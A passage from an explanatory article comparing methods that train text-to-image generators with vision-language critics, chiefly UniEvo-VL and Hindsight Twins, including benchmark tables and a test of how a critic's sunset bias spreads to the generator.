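4. The generator starts again from the original prompt. At each of the six noisiest of its 20 steps, a slowly updated copy of the generator predicts the next change with the revised prompt. Training moves the generator's own prediction, made with the original prompt, towards the copy's prediction.

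The aim is to make the short prompt work as well as the revised one. A reward gives one number for a whole image, whereas this method gives a target for every number in the latent at each of the six steps. The table shows results for Qwen-Image-2512 with two critics, one from the Qwen-VL family and one from OpenAI:

| Training | GenEval | GenEval 2 | Lettering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.747 | 32.6 | 0.771 |
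| Qwen critic | 0.808 | 32.4 | 0.761 |
| Qwen critic, with revised prompts checked | 0.818 | 35.1 | 0.790 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna as critic | 0.882 | 35.5 | 0.775 |

Without the check in step 3, the Qwen critic helped only on GenEval. The gains on GenEval 2 are small in every version, even though, according to the later Hindsight Twins paper, UniEvo-VL's training prompts for that benchmark were the same 800 used in the test.

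Wu and colleagues also tested having the critic revise the prompt at generation time, which takes an extra attempt for each image. On GenEval 2, one revision raised the untrained model's score by 10.6 points, while training with checked prompts raised it by 3.2. The gain from training was therefore less than a third of the gain from revision, though on GenEval it was nearly 90%. One revision also helped the trained model, raising its GenEval 2 score from 35.1 to 46.2.

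Qwen-Image-2.1, a newer generator, improved much more, with its GenEval 2 score rising from 13.3 to 40.4. Wu and colleagues call it the stronger of the two generators, yet it started far below Qwen-Image-2512's 32.6. It may do badly with short prompts, as models trained on long captions often do. If so, much of the improvement would come from learning to handle short prompts rather than from correcting particular mistakes.

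Training helped most on prompts where the original model had scored badly. Prompts that had scored well lost between 1 and 4 points out of 100. Part of this pattern is probably chance, because after an unusually bad or good image, the next one tends to be closer to average.

### When the critic's habits spread to the generator

Revised prompts contain more than the correction. In *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a generator given the prompt "four brown monkeys" drew three. The critic's revision restored the number but also put the monkeys on a mossy log in golden sunset light. A generator that learns to match predictions made from this text also learns to add logs and sunsets.

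The critic can't avoid this by changing only the wrong part. The user's prompt already says "four", so correcting the number leaves the prompt unchanged, and there is nothing to learn. The critic has to write a longer prompt instead. In tests by Li and colleagues, a typical prompt grew from 10 words to between 22 and 25, and 59% to 74% of the revisions added a setting or lighting that no one had requested.

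Li and colleagues took 1,146 failed images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and compared predictions for the same noisy image under differently worded prompts, to separate the effect of the correction from the effect of the new scenery. At high noise levels, where the layout forms, the correction accounted for only about 6% of the squared size of the change the revised prompt produced.

Their method, Hindsight Twins, isolates the correction by using two descriptions that differ only in the error. The critic writes its revision with a blank where the faulty phrase belongs. The program fills the blank once with "four brown monkeys" and once with "three brown monkeys". Both descriptions contain the log and the sunset, so these largely cancel when the program subtracts one prediction from the other:

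> target = prediction with user's prompt + 2*λσ* × (prediction with correct description − prediction with faulty description)

Here *σ* is the noise level, from 0 to 1, and *λ* sets the strength of the correction. The formula resembles guidance, but it amplifies the difference between predictions for the correct and faulty descriptions instead of the difference between predictions with and without a prompt. Suppose the prediction for one number is 0.30 with the user's prompt, 0.50 with the correct description and 0.46 with the faulty one. Matching the revised prompt would set the target at 0.50, with most of the change coming from the scenery. With a *λ* of 2 and a noise level of 0.75, Hindsight Twins sets it at 0.30 + 3 × 0.04 = 0.42, with the whole change coming from the number of monkeys.

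Text encoders mix information between words, so "three" also slightly changes the vectors for "mossy log". The program therefore copies the vectors outside the blank from one description to the other. For images that the critic accepts, the target is the model's earlier prediction, which helps preserve what already works. After each round, the improved generator supplies the predictions for the next.

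Li and colleagues trained on half of the 800 prompts in GenEval 2 and tested on the other half. The table compares Hindsight Twins with three alternatives. The "Revised prompt" method matches that prompt's predictions directly, much as UniEvo-VL does. "Mixed contrast" subtracts the prediction for the user's original prompt with the error inserted ("three brown monkeys"), so the scenery doesn't cancel.

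| Training | Qwen-Image-2512 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | FLUX.2-klein |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 33.9 | 19.6 | 23.5 |
| DiffusionNFT | 33.3 | 19.8 | 23.0 |
| Revised prompt | 33.5 | 21.4 | 20.0 |
| Mixed contrast | 40.9 | 29.1 | 27.3 |
| Hindsight Twins | 45.3 | 30.7 | 25.4 |

Hindsight Twins improved the three generators by 11.4, 11.1 and 1.9 points. On FLUX.2-klein, the mixed contrast scored higher after the six rounds in the table, but Hindsight Twins scored higher after twelve, with 31.4 against 29.3. All three generators also improved when scored by InternVL, a judge from a different model family.

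The comparison puts DiffusionNFT at a disadvantage because it normally learns from several images per prompt and had only one here. In another test on Qwen-Image-2512, with four images per prompt, DiffusionNFT raised the score from 31.8 to 37.8. Hindsight Twins reached 48.8 with one image per prompt, in less than a third of the time. Neither comparison tests Hindsight Twins against a long run of reinforcement learning on large groups of images.

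### The sunset test

To measure how easily habits spread, Li and colleagues told the critic to describe every scene as lit by a warm sunset. This hardly affected its judgement of errors, since it agreed with the ordinary critic on about 99% of its decisions to accept or reject an image. They then trained each generator with this critic and counted the test images with sunset light:

| Training | Qwen-Image-2512 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | FLUX.2-klein |
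| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.4% | 2.2% | 2.7% |
| Revised prompt | 87.1% | 82.1% | 85.0% |
| Mixed contrast | 98.6% | 99.6% | 89.9% |
| Hindsight Twins | 1.2% | 2.4% | 2.1% |

Critics that favoured cold light or the look of old film gave similar results. The GenEval 2 score doesn't penalise an unrequested sunset, because a prompt such as "four brown monkeys" doesn't rule one out. On FLUX.2-klein, the mixed contrast improved the score while putting a sunset in nine out of ten images, so a developer who looked only at the score would miss the problem.

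Limiting the critic to small changes of emphasis doesn't solve the problem. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, training on these small revisions left the score at its original level, and the score for Hindsight Twins fell from 30.9 to 24.8. The extra scenery apparently gives the generator useful context for the correction, as long as the program subtracts that scenery afterwards.

Hindsight Twins has side effects, though. With the ordinary critic, the share of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's images with a plain background rose from 62% to 76%, and to 83% after nine rounds. Li and colleagues present this as a sign that no scenery leaked in, but users didn't ask for this change of style.

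The improvement also varies by skill. In a run on Qwen-Image-2512 that used all 800 prompts for both training and testing, accuracy rose from 75% to 90% on attributes, from 67% to 75% on counts and from 34% to 47% on actions, but stayed at about 61% on positions. Li and colleagues suggest that swapping a phrase such as "left of" gives the generator only weak guidance about layout. Flow-GRPO, which uses a detector to check where the objects are, made its largest gain on positions.

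Gains on other tests were smaller. The GenEval score rose by 3.4 points out of 100 for Qwen-Image-2512, 6.8 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 1.1 for FLUX.2-klein. On OneIG-Bench, which has more detailed prompts, the gains were about 1 to 3 points. All of these results come from automatic judges.

### How self-supervised are these methods?

MI-TUNE best fits the term "self-supervised", since it generates and selects images with one model, at least when it uses no images from another model. It needs no new labels, but it still depends on earlier human work because that model learned from captioned pictures, and people wrote many of the captions.

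The term "self-improvement" fits less well when a critic is involved. A vision-language model learns to count objects and name colours from captions, questions and answers, many of them written by people, and developers often tune such models on human judgements too, so human labels still reach the generator indirectly. When GPT-5.6-Luna corrects Qwen-Image, the generator learns from another company's model, which is closer to teaching than to self-improvement. "Training without new human labels" describes these methods more accurately.

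The critic also limits what the generator can learn. UniEvo-VL did best on GenEval with GPT-5.6-Luna as the critic. Hindsight Twins improved Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium by 11.1 points with a Qwen critic, but by only 5.8 with an InternVL critic. InternVL may be a worse critic, or the Qwen critic may benefit from sharing some errors with the judge, which is also a Qwen model.

The critic in Hindsight Twins also gets GenEval 2's ready-made list of questions for each prompt. For ordinary requests, a language model would have to write the list and could leave requirements out, as happened with EPIC.

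Li and colleagues tested the effect of bad criticism by randomly replacing critiques with ones meant for other images. With half of them replaced, the score on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium fell only from 30.9 to 28.4. Random mistakes push the generator in different directions and partly cancel out, but a consistent mistake would push it the same way each time. If the critic always accepts six monkeys when the prompt asks for seven, the program treats those images as correct, and each round trains the generator to keep drawing six.
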